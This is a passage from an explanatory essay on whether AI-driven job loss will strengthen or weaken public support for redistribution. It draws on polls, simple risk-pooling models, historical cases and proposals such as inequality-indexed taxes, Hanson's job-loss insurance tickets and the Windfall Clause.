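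Party loyalty may also be starting to affect the answers. *The Politics of AI* found no clear difference through 2025 between Democrats and Republicans in perceived risk of losing a job to AI, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. If that gap grows, it will be harder to tell whether fear of AI changes people's politics or the reverse.

### Which policies Americans say they want

The widest test of policies is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a group that wants everyone to share the gains from AI, and its pollster, Blue Rose Research. It covers 79 ideas, including new taxes, wage insurance and a public investment fund. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it, with no "don't know" option. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the 79 policies. The dozen most popular had leads of more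 than 40 points, which means at least 70 per cent supported each one.

Policies on jobs and training did much better than taxes, income support or public ownership. CSAIP also reports strong support for moving money from companies and the richest people to workers, and for holding AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect them, not to "run the industry or hand out checks". This is consistent with the OECD's survey, in which robot taxes were popular among people who fear AI.

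CSAIP's method is better than most because people who have read one opposing argument are less likely to agree with an idea merely because it sounds pleasant. But CSAIP admits that taxes on AI and public ownership are the least familiar ideas on the list, and respondents had to give an opinion on them after a sentence or two. Mentioning AI also did not make policies more popular. Of the 48 ideas that referred to AI, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that did not, if CSAIP counted both groups in the same way. Americans may like many economic policies whether or not a new technology is used to justify them.

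Who pays matters as well. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund various programmes. Support was 74 per cent each for training displaced workers and creating jobs, 70 per cent for larger unemployment insurance and 59 per cent for a universal basic income. In all four questions a few rich companies pay, so even a basic income looks cheap to the person answering. The insurance motive is about what people will pay for their own protection, and we can learn almost nothing about that from these answers.

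In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, and a public fund would hold them, vote at shareholders' meetings and eventually send people money (Fortune, 2026). That month the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the proposal (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). A random half read that Sanders had proposed the law, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 per cent with his name and 69 per cent without it, a difference about as large as chance could produce.

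The senator's name mattered more among Republicans, 59 per cent of whom supported the unnamed senator's proposal and 48 per cent Sanders's, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Support was highest among young adults, at 81 per cent. It was fairly even across income and education groups, although expectations of gaining from AI differ between those groups, so the people who want a share of the AI companies don't seem to be mainly those who expect to need it.

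Verasight's question described the fund as "owned by the American public" and offered no "don't know" option. It did not mention that pension savers hold shares in some of the companies that build AI, or that the tax might discourage investment. The Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) shows how much such choices can matter. In February 2025 it asked about a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, without mentioning AI. Only 10 per cent of voters could correctly say what such a fund is. Given a definition, 36 per cent favoured one owned by the federal government, 37 per cent opposed it and 27 per cent were not sure.

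Without the unsure voters, support rises to 49 per cent, still 20 points below Verasight's figure. The polls were taken 16 months apart among different groups, but the obvious difference is that one fund would get its money from AI companies and the other had no specified source. Respondents weren't told what either fund would pay them or when, so the polls can't show whether they wanted a fund as insurance against losing their own income.

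## Would AI end shared risk?

People need insurance against a loss only while they don't know whether it will happen to them. AI could make far more people unsure about their income, and later end that uncertainty permanently. For example, 100 voters might each earn $40,000 and, as in the simple model, want a tax rate equal to their own chance of losing all their earnings next year.

Before AI, 70 of them face a 4 per cent risk and 30 face 24 per cent. As with the ten workers earlier, the average risk is 10 per cent and the majority sets a tax of 4 per cent.

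Then AI begins to replace people in ways nobody can predict. A degree or a long record with one employer no longer helps much in predicting who is safe, and all 100 come to think they have a 40 per cent chance of losing their job. They agree on a tax of 40 per cent. If 40 of them lose their jobs, the other 60 pay $16,000 each, which gives every claimant $24,000, the same as the workers take home.

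Finally, suppose AI does most of the work. Ninety voters have lost their earnings for good, and ten are safe because they own part of the AI or do something it cannot. Under the rule, the 90 still prefer a tax of 100 per cent and the ten prefer zero, but nobody has a risk left to insure against. The 90 have a claim on the income of the ten, who gain nothing by paying it.

| Stage | What voters know or believe | Tax they want | Who wins a vote |
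|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 face a 4% risk, 30 face 24% | 4% or 24% | The 70 |
| Confused transition | All 100 think their risk is 40% | 40% | Everyone agrees |
| Afterwards | 90 have lost their earnings, 10 are safe | 100% or 0% | The 90, if votes still decide |

Much of the disagreement about AI and solidarity is about timing. Writers who think AI will create shared risk mostly describe the transition, while those who think AI will end it mostly describe the stage that follows. Both groups are extrapolating, since no country has been through either.

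### Income moves from wages to capital

Extra capital has usually helped workers. A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate tools, each new tool earns them less and each hour of work is worth more. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this pattern will end once machines can work without people. Additional robots would then stay useful however many there already were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

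That would matter less if everyone owned a similar share of the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from zero (everyone has the same) to one (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of what they own in property, usually their own home, which contributes nothing to making or running robots. Trammell suggests that without new policy the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

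American data already point in this direction. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports official figures showing that workers received 52.8 per cent of output in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest share since records began in 1947. At the 2000 share, workers would now receive about a fifth more from the same output. Corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in a single quarter.

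AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of income so far. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Barr said the decline began in 2001. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Unemployment was still relatively low in 2026, when workers' share reached its lowest point. So a lot of income can shift from wages to profits while most people keep their jobs, and such a shift creates no obvious group of claimants.

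AI will affect some workers differently from others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of worker. Wages fall for those who compete directly with AI, such as translators, legal clerks and programmers who do routine work. Wages grow in line with the economy for those who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it, such as doctors, teachers and nurses. Wages grow fastest for the engineers and researchers who build AI.

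This resembles the first stage of the example more than the last. If 30 of the 100 voters are translators and clerks, the other 70 are safe, and most of them are getting richer. But in the model, AI always needs people to build it. If AI takes over that work too, the engineers lose their advantage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI, but adds that manual workers may do better than office workers while robots are scarce. A plumber could therefore overtake a lawyer in income before both fell behind the owners of capital and AI.

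### When owners no longer need workers

People who own machines have always needed people to run them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this need for workers is one of only two reasons states and companies look after ordinary people. Workers bring in taxes and profits, so a government builds schools and a software company offers its programmers free meals. The other reason is that people can threaten those in power, by voting them out or rebelling. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason, and Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse.

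The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than their wealth would suggest. A government funded by oil gains little revenue by educating its people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, and in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

Some rulers of resource-rich countries are much more generous than others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers in such countries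 spend on welfare when they believe their survival in power depends on it. If that is right, the second reason can sustain transfers without the first, but only where rulers fear losing power.

Norway is a more hopeful case. About 30 per cent of its government's revenue comes from oil, and it has one of the world's most generous welfare states. Norwegians had a stable democracy and national insurance before oil production began, so the voters who decided how to use the money already expected to share it. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so the country's welfare state has never had to rely on generosity towards people whose work and taxes were not needed.

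*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) goes further than Drago and Laine, describing a worst case, not a forecast, in which the rich withdraw from society altogether. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, blacksmith and butcher, and lived among them. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and pays for food, cooks and cleaners, and the state collects tax at each step. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots farmed its land and kept its house, it would have nothing to sell and no wages to pay. The state would have nothing to tax, and the family would lose the everyday contact with other people that sustains sympathy.

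Complete withdrawal seems unlikely, because even very rich families would want chips, medicines and land that belong to someone else, and governments can tax trade in those. Carvalho's less extreme claim, that owners would lose their material interest in other people's health and education, does not require complete withdrawal.

### Could AI put everyone at risk instead?

The opposite argument is that AI could create something close to a real veil of ignorance. People who expect small changes can assume their lives in ten years will look much like they do now, but people who expect AI to transform every industry have to allow for ending up almost anywhere, including far below where they started. That gives them a selfish reason to want a decent life for whoever comes out badly.

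The argument is strongest for well-paid professionals. AI can do much of the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers, who would mostly have been among the 70 safe voters. Suppose the risk of 25 of those 70 rises from 4 to 30 per cent and nothing else changes. The average risk rises only from 10 to 16.5 per cent, but the change reaches the voters in the middle. Now 55 voters want a tax of at least 24 per cent, so the majority's choice jumps from 4 to 24 per cent.

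Professionals also have to notice their own risk before their support for redistribution jumps. Lall found that workers in occupations exposed to AI tend to expect gains from it and to want less redistribution, so the jump may not come until layoffs begin.

Owners cannot be sure of their position either, since AI could change the price of almost every asset. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog essay replying to Laine, points out that IBM was not the great winner of the computing revolution, and Yahoo was not the great winner of the internet. Carvalho makes a similar point about Cisco, which supplied equipment for the early internet while Google and Amazon made the lasting profits. If AI becomes cheap to build, the companies that lead today may not earn much from it.

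But investors can protect themselves against this uncertainty without the state's help. Someone who puts $100,000 into each of ten companies and loses everything in nine still ends up with $2 million if the tenth grows twentyfold. Most workers' only valuable asset is their own labour, which they cannot spread over ten careers. A lawyer with savings can buy shares in the companies that might replace her, but the 42 per cent of Americans who own no shares don't have that protection. The more that professionals can hedge in this way, the less they need a common scheme, much as good private insurance weakens the case for a public one.

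Anxiety about the future does not always lead to support for redistribution. Well-paid people in Silicon Valley talk about the danger of falling into a "permanent underclass", although the evidence for how many believe it is anecdotal. People with this fear might vote for a high floor under everyone's income, or they might work harder, save more and acquire shares while they still can. Friedman and Iversen would expect the second response in a very unequal society.

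Some people may lose faith in the institutions that would have to run the scheme. *What is Work For?* (2026) used British survey data to group workers by what they value in a job. The group it calls transactional was the most likely to expect AI to harm the country's political system, and was keener to dismantle existing political institutions than workers who value the work itself.

The period of shared uncertainty might also be short. Iversen and Rehm argue that better information splits a risk pool, and AI would supply a lot of information, through both the first layoffs and its own predictions. Suppose that a year into the transition, 60 of the 100 voters learn that their risk is 10 per cent and 40 learn that theirs is 85. The average is still 40 per cent, but the majority now wants a tax of 10 per cent, and each person who loses a job gets $6,000 instead of $24,000. For this to happen,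 the 60 need only know that they are safer than the rest.

A slow, erratic transition would sustain solidarity better than a quick one. If AI displaced programmers one year, accountants the next and surgeons the year after, in an order no one expected, people would have little reason to trust any estimate of their own risk.

### Why workers cannot insure one another against AI

A tax of 40 per cent works in the confused transition only if 60 of the 100 people keep their jobs. The rule that the best tax equals one's own risk assumes that when everyone faces a 40 per cent risk, about 40 in every 100 will become claimants. Suppose instead there is a four in nine chance that AI takes 90 of the 100 jobs at once and a five in nine chance that it takes none. Each voter still has a 40 per cent chance of losing their earnings, but there will be either 90 claimants or none.

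If AI takes no jobs, nobody claims from the pool. If it takes 90 of 100 jobs, the ten people still at work pay 40 per cent of their $40,000 wages, and each of the other 90 gets less than $1,800. Even if the ten gave up their whole wages and all 100 people shared the money equally, each would get only $4,000. Economists describe losses that hit many people at once as correlated, and if only wages go into the pool, no tax rate can raise enough to cover them.

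Saving in advance would help only a little. Forty per cent of everyone's wages for a year is $1.6 million, while paying each of the 90 a $20,000 benefit costs $1.8 million a year, so a year of saving would cover less than 11 months of benefits. Many people also lose their jobs at once in a recession, but a government can borrow in the bad years and repay once people are back at work. If the work never returns, workers have no good years in which to repay.

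However, if AI does the work of the 90 and output is unchanged, the $3.6 million a year they used to earn goes to the owners of the AI. A 40 per cent tax on that income and on the ten remaining wages raises $1.6 million, or about $17,800 for each of the 90. Because owners gain when workers lose, a pool that includes both can cover a loss that workers alone cannot.

The owners of AI companies may live in another country. Carvalho explains how an AI company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own subsidiaries for using it, so that little profit appears where taxes are high. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI could then have more people claiming benefits without the owners' taxes to help fund them. Drago and Laine add that any state that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income may fall behind states that do not.

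The owners might have to pay surprisingly little, according to *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), by an economist on the blog Marginal Revolution. Workers' total income is the size of the economy multiplied by their share of it, so a smaller share of a much larger economy can leave them no worse off. The baseline is a future without AI in which the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and workers get 60 per cent of it. The table gives the yearly transfer that would bring workers' total income after ten years up to what it would be in that future.

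| View of AI | Yearly growth | Workers' share after ten years | Transfer needed, as a share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces some workers but adds little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| It also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| It replaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

On this arithmetic, disappointing AI could be harder to compensate for than it looks, because it takes income from workers without making anyone much richer. But the calculation covers workers as a group, and their total income can hold steady while most of them earn nothing. If the ten safe voters earned $400,000 each, they would have the same total income as 100 people on $40,000, so the table would require no transfer even though the other 90 had no income. Marginal Revolution accepts that particular occupations could lose heavily. It also suggests compensating workers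 by cutting payroll taxes, which would not help people who have lost their jobs.

Jackson and Kanik address the division among workers directly, and their results suggest that who has to pay for redistribution changes over time. When one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces. During that period, a tax on profits cannot cover the losses, so the workers who gain from AI have to pay as well. Later the profits outgrow the losses, and a profit tax is enough.

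In a competitive market, the tax on workers who gain from AI depends on what the transfers are meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rises at first and then falls, because the same sum becomes a smaller share of growing incomes. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the tax has to keep rising. The hardest time politically is probably early on, when software engineers and other workers who gain would have to support displaced translators. Those who gain are numerous, they vote, and they may still think they earned their higher pay.

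### Votes and the threat of revolt

After separation, the ten would have no insurance motive to support redistribution, but everyone else could outvote them. Astral Codex Ten considers it quite likely that governments would stay democratic and that voters would tax the owners heavily. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today because they think the economy depends on investors might feel differently about taxing rich people who never work and, with better medicine, never die. The standard account, in which people vote for their present self-interest, also predicts heavy taxes, since nearly everyone's income would be far below the average.

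This reasoning is much weaker if AI displaces fewer people. If 40 of the 100 lose their earnings, the 60 who are safe have the majority, and if they vote only from self-interest, the 40 get nothing. In a democracy, the displaced are in most danger when there are many of them but not enough to win a vote. A country where AI eventually displaces most people would probably first go through a period when the displaced are a large minority, and laws passed in that period could make the later majority less powerful.

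Democracies with similar inequality before taxes and transfers also end up with very different levels afterwards. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) reports that in 2019 the Gini coefficient before taxes and transfers was 0.505 in the United States, 0.508 in Britain and 0.512 in Finland. Afterwards it was 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Differences in pensions and employment explain part of the initial similarity, but a majority with an interest in redistribution does not always get the same amount of it.

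The owners might also have a veto in practice. Carvalho expects that governments would lose income tax revenue just as demand for benefits rose, and would need a deal with the AI companies to replace the lost revenue. That deal would give the companies a say over what the state pays for.

Before workers had the vote, fear of revolution gave the rich another reason to redistribute. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models a society in which the rich hold power and the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution. When the threat appears, the rich can offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so the offer may not be enough. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set the taxes every year.

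Whether a promise of redistribution can prevent a revolution depends on how often the threat of revolution returns. Suppose the rich can pay each poor person at most $10,000 a year, and pay only in years when revolution threatens. A successful revolution would give each poor person an extra $5,000 a year for ever, and people value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. If the threat returns in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only $1,900 a year, and the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If it returns in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth $8,200 a year and they accept it. The promise and revolution are worth the same to the poor when the threat returns in about 44 years out of 100.

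So a frequent threat of revolution makes extending the vote less necessary. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century without first becoming a democracy. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

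AI would probably make the threat rarer. Workers cannot threaten to strike if nobody needs their labour. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial recognition systems, and that these systems reduce it. In a purely theoretical model, Ova finds that people get used to a lower standard of living within about four to nine years, after which revolution is no longer possible. Personalised news feeds also make it harder for angry people to know how many others are angry. In the example, a rarer threat reduces the value of a promise of transfers and makes the vote more valuable.

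Two of the model's assumptions matter more in an economy run by AI than they did in the nineteenth century. The first is that any revolution succeeds, which is doubtful if the owners have robots to defend them. Successful revolutionaries might gain more than before, though, since the captured machines would keep producing without their former owners. The second is that the rich can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have parties and organisations, but how hard depends partly on how badly the excluded can disrupt the economy.

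Transfers may not even prevent unrest. *What is Work For?* cites research suggesting that generous welfare states did little to soften the political backlash against earlier technological change. Owners who paid only to prevent unrest would have less reason to keep paying if it continued.

### Are settled norms enough?

Almost every developed country already pays large sums to support its elderly, disabled and destitute, although their labour has little market value. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use this to answer the fear that a basic income would rest on a "fragile equilibrium". A rich person who evades tax faces courts and inspectors funded by other rich people's taxes. Each rich person pays because the others would enforce the law against anyone who didn't, and such an arrangement could last indefinitely, though Trammell and Ho do not say that it will.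 A shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset it, and they understand why people might want the firmer guarantee that owning capital could give.

Nearly everyone would still expect to grow old. Pensions are the largest of these transfers, and the taxpayers who fund them hope to receive them. Many also have parents whom they would otherwise have to support. Carvalho, who fears that elites will abandon everyone else, doubts that any American government could end Social Security, the public pension scheme. But its support comes from tens of millions of voters who are counting on the money. After separation, the ten safe people would not expect to become jobless, so the popularity of pensions is weak evidence of how generous they would be to people without jobs.

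Some existing transfers do go to people whose position the taxpayer can never share. The clearest case is adults disabled since birth, whom rich countries support with little controversy. Fairness and sympathy must explain most of this support, although parents may also fear having a child who needs the same help. But the group is small. If two people in every 100 need $20,000 each, the other 98 each pay about $400 a year. If 90 people needed the same benefit, the other ten would each pay $180,000. That would be 45 per cent of their income if the country's income were still $4 million and all of it went to them. With an economy ten times larger it would be 4.5 per cent, so rapid growth would make such a norm much more affordable.

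The very rich are another test, since they pay for public pensions they will never need. They have no insurance motive, yet the transfers continue, as Trammell and Ho would expect. But the rich pay under laws that a much larger group of voters wants to keep. Their compliance is good evidence that a majority can make a minority that doesn't need the insurance pay year after year, but weak evidence that the minority would keep paying if the majority lost its power.

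Poor people in other countries come closest to being protected by the norm alone. Taxpayers in rich countries will never be in their position and do not depend on most of them for work, and the poor abroad cannot vote in those countries. Rich democracies spend, on average, less than half of one per cent of national income on foreign aid, but a quarter to a third on insuring their own citizens. Distance and nationality explain some of that gap, and workers displaced by AI would be fellow citizens. They would start with the vote, a record of paying in, and friends and relatives who are not at risk. Their children would have the vote, but might not have that record or those ties.

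## Could people agree to share before they know who gains from AI?

Suppose 100 people each earn $40,000, and all of them know that AI will soon double their combined income to $8 million. Ten of them will own the AI and earn $710,000 each, and the other 90 will earn $10,000 each. Nobody yet knows who the ten will be, so everyone has a one in ten chance of being an owner. Assuming that sharing does not reduce what the group produces, the last column of the table shows the guaranteed income that a person with logarithmic utility would find as good as taking that chance.

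| Agreement | Each owner gets | Each of the other 90 gets | Equally good certain income, before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $710,000 | $10,000 | $15,300 |
| Half of all income pooled and divided equally | $395,000 | $45,000 | $55,900 |
| All income pooled | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Without sharing, everyone would rather keep $40,000 than take a chance on AI, even though it doubles the average income. With half of all income pooled, everyone would welcome AI, and even the unlucky 90 would be better off than before. But once the ten know who they are, each could gain another $315,000 by leaving the agreement. Participants in the laboratory experiments also chose much lower taxes once they knew they would be paying. The agreement therefore has to be an early commitment, a binding one made before anyone knows who will receive the gains.

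### Why nobody could buy this insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, begin with an ideal market in which people can insure against the effects of new inventions before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. If an invention then lowered wages, the winners' contracts would require them to compensate the losers, so everyone would gain from new technology and nobody would have a reason to oppose it. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating workers makes an economy more efficient, and that people who oppose it in the name of free markets have misunderstood what an ideal free market would do.

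The argument is about a hypothetical contract, which may persuade some owners that compensation is fair but which no court can enforce. Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why real contracts of this kind don't exist.

Timing is one obstacle to insuring wages against AI. If the chance of losing a $40,000 wage next year is one in a thousand, a fair premium for a year's pay is $40. If the chance rises to one in five, the premium is $8,000. To insure against that increase as well, workers would have had to buy cover before AI was a serious possibility, perhaps before they were born. Writing a contract about something nobody has invented yet is also hard, so the policy would have to cover any technology that lowers wages.

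The natural sellers of this insurance are the entrepreneurs who expect to gain, and they know more about the technology than the workers who would buy it. They would also have little reason to work hard if they had signed away all their profits. Korinek and Stiglitz think this incentive problem is serious only for full insurance. They doubt that the young Bill Gates would have acted very differently if he had been told that the government would take half of everything he made above $10 billion.

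Governments can instead redistribute after it is clear who has gained from AI. Korinek and Stiglitz think innovators should want this, because workers who expect to lose from a technology will sensibly resist it. But any one innovator adds little to inequality and gains a lot by avoiding tax. Innovators can also promise to share once they are rich enough, then repeatedly decide that they aren't there yet. Several writers have therefore proposed ways to agree on the terms in advance.

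### Taxes that rise with inequality

Robert Shiller, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, suggested putting the insurance into the tax system. Under the plan in *The Rising Tide Tax System* (Burman, Shiller and colleagues, 2006), Congress would set a target for how after-tax income is distributed, and the tax authority would adjust rates each year to stay near it. In 2002, the top 1 per cent of American households received 13.4 per cent of income before federal taxes and 11.4 per cent after. If their pre-tax share grew, their rates would rise and poorer households would get larger tax credits.

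The target would be the existing distribution, however unequal, because that is where people start when they make the agreement. If inequality fell, taxes on the rich would fall too. Burman and colleagues say this makes the scheme insurance, since neither side knows who will end up paying. If everyone already expects inequality to rise, it is closer to ordinary redistribution. The rich might still accept it, because voters who are sure of a share in economic growth are less likely to block the policies that produce it.

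Holding the distribution fixed might require very high tax rates, which discourage work, so Burman and colleagues prefer partial indexing. If the top 1 per cent's share after tax would otherwise grow from 11.4 to 20 per cent, a scheme that offset a quarter of the increase would hold it to about 17.9 per cent.

Shiller, Ian Ayres and Aaron Edlin apply the idea to AI in *The AI age requires inequality insurance*, published in Gulf Times. They imagine a country where the top 1 per cent earns 20 per cent of pre-tax income, and AI raises this to 100 per cent. An 80 per cent tax on that group, paid out to everyone else, would only restore the old pre-tax distribution. Paying for the government too would take a higher rate. They accept that the scheme could not fully insure people against such an extreme change, but think a less extreme one is much more likely.

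The rule would also face practical difficulties. American income statistics appear about two years late, so Burman and colleagues suggest collecting a small premium from all taxpayers and sending rebates when the figures arrive. In a recession that hurt the rich most, the rule would cut their taxes and raise everyone else's. Politicians would want to suspend it then, but the rich would have no reason to agree to a rule that only ever worked against them. An index based on taxable income would miss much of what AI adds to the fortunes of its owners, because a founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no American income tax on the gain until they sell. Burman and colleagues mention a broader measure that includes such gains.

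Psychological research suggests that people are more principled about distant choices. In one experiment, students were more likely to say they would help a friend rather than work extra hours for a promotion if the choice was a year away than if it was next week. This is a good reason to ask voters early, but it also suggests that some will regret their answer when they have to pay.

### Insurance that pays if robots take most jobs

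On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a private market. Suppose a bank puts $100 into a global fund of shares, bonds and property, then splits the investment into two tickets. The holder of one ticket gets the investment if machines take most jobs before a certain date, and the holder of the other gets it if they don't. Workers might buy the first ticket for $5 and investors the second for $95. If most jobs survive, the investors make $5, and if machines take them, the workers get the whole investment.

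Workers therefore pay a small premium, investors bear the loss, and courts enforce the deal as they would any other property claim. The fund already holds the money for every claim when disaster strikes, so it avoids the problem that makes a wage-funded pool fail. The ticket price would also be a public forecast of the danger.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that policy replaces only one year's pay. To replace the wage for life from a fund that earns 5 per cent, a worker would need $600,000, and a fair premium would be $6,000 a year, or a fifth of the wage. If AI made investments much more profitable, a smaller fund would be enough.

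The trigger is hard to get right. Hanson suggests that the tickets might pay if the share of adults who work or look for work fell from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years. The share is roughly 60 per cent in the United States. If it fell only to 15 per cent, or took 12 years to fall from 35 per cent to below 10, workers who had paid for decades would get nothing. Tickets with a looser trigger would pay out more often but cost more.

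Hanson writes that he has yet to persuade any of the many people he has known who say they are very worried about AI to act on the idea. Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that most people see little effect of AI on their own lives, and that many live from one pay cheque to the next. One reader asked why owners powerful enough to let everyone else starve would honour the tickets. Hanson answered that people who own capital usually want to protect property rights, and that he thinks relying on the goodness of voters is riskier. Only 6 per cent of American workers in the Ipsos poll expected AI to replace their own job, so few are likely to pay even $300 a year. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy the tickets for their employees, and cities for their residents, though he suspects that current regulations would first have to change.

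### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is an idea under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that promising to share only profits above an enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, would cost a company almost nothing, because it would almost certainly never earn that much. If many companies made the promise and kept it, everyone else would have a valuable guarantee.

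In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract for such an agreement. A company would sign it with an independent body that would distribute the money and could sue if the company didn't pay. The payment would depend on the company's yearly profit as a share of world output. They offer these rates as an illustration.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part given away |
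|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 the world produces $268 trillion and one company makes a $5 trillion profit from AI. Under the Clause, it owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, almost a tenth of its profit. If ten billion people shared this equally, each would get $49 a year. The money could pay for a great deal of help for the poorest, but it could not replace people's wages.

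The payment also depends on one company being far ahead. If five companies earned $1 trillion each, the total profit would be the same, but each would owe only about $7 billion, for a total of $37 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could stop the obvious ways of avoiding payment. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary, so the contract should count the whole group's profits. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. Paying shareholders money that the company owed under the contract would be illegal. Moving abroad would not cancel the contract, which is an advantage over a national tax. They admit other loopholes probably remain, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the Clause.

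The strongest reason to sign early is that the promise costs less. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 that has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. If it discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, the promise costs it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. If the windfall were only ten years away and its chance had risen to 20 per cent, the same promise would cost $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. Signing would win the company goodwill from staff and the public, and might head off harsher taxes, but few boards would pay that much for either.

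OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has already changed its pledge to limit investors' returns as the prospect of a windfall came closer. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it set the limit for its first investors at 100 times what they had put in. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this limit as a precedent for the Windfall Clause. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave its non-profit foundation a stake of about a quarter of the company. The foundation may gain a lot from this stake, but the limit lasted only six years and ended before any investor had reached it.

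### Benefits and taxes that start automatically

Governments can also decide in advance how to respond to a crisis. Since 1970 an American programme has lengthened unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. In its policy framework, the AI company Anthropic (2026) observes that this programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The company wants an extension that starts automatically in every state.

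Anthropic's framework has three levels. With unemployment around 5 per cent, the government would give people investment accounts and top up the pay of workers who had to take worse jobs. At around 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment rose above any past peak, it would support a large share of the workforce for years and gradually shift benefits from a percentage of old wages towards the same minimum for everyone. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) likewise recommends insurance against lost income if AI causes brief unemployment and an income guarantee if joblessness lasts. But Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the worst case, so its plan is least definite for the case in which an early commitment would matter most.

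Other proposals differ in what starts the payments. According to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, OpenAI suggested in April 2026 that income support, wage insurance and cash payments should expand when job losses from AI pass a set limit, then shrink as the labour market recovers. Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill that would start a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two quarters.

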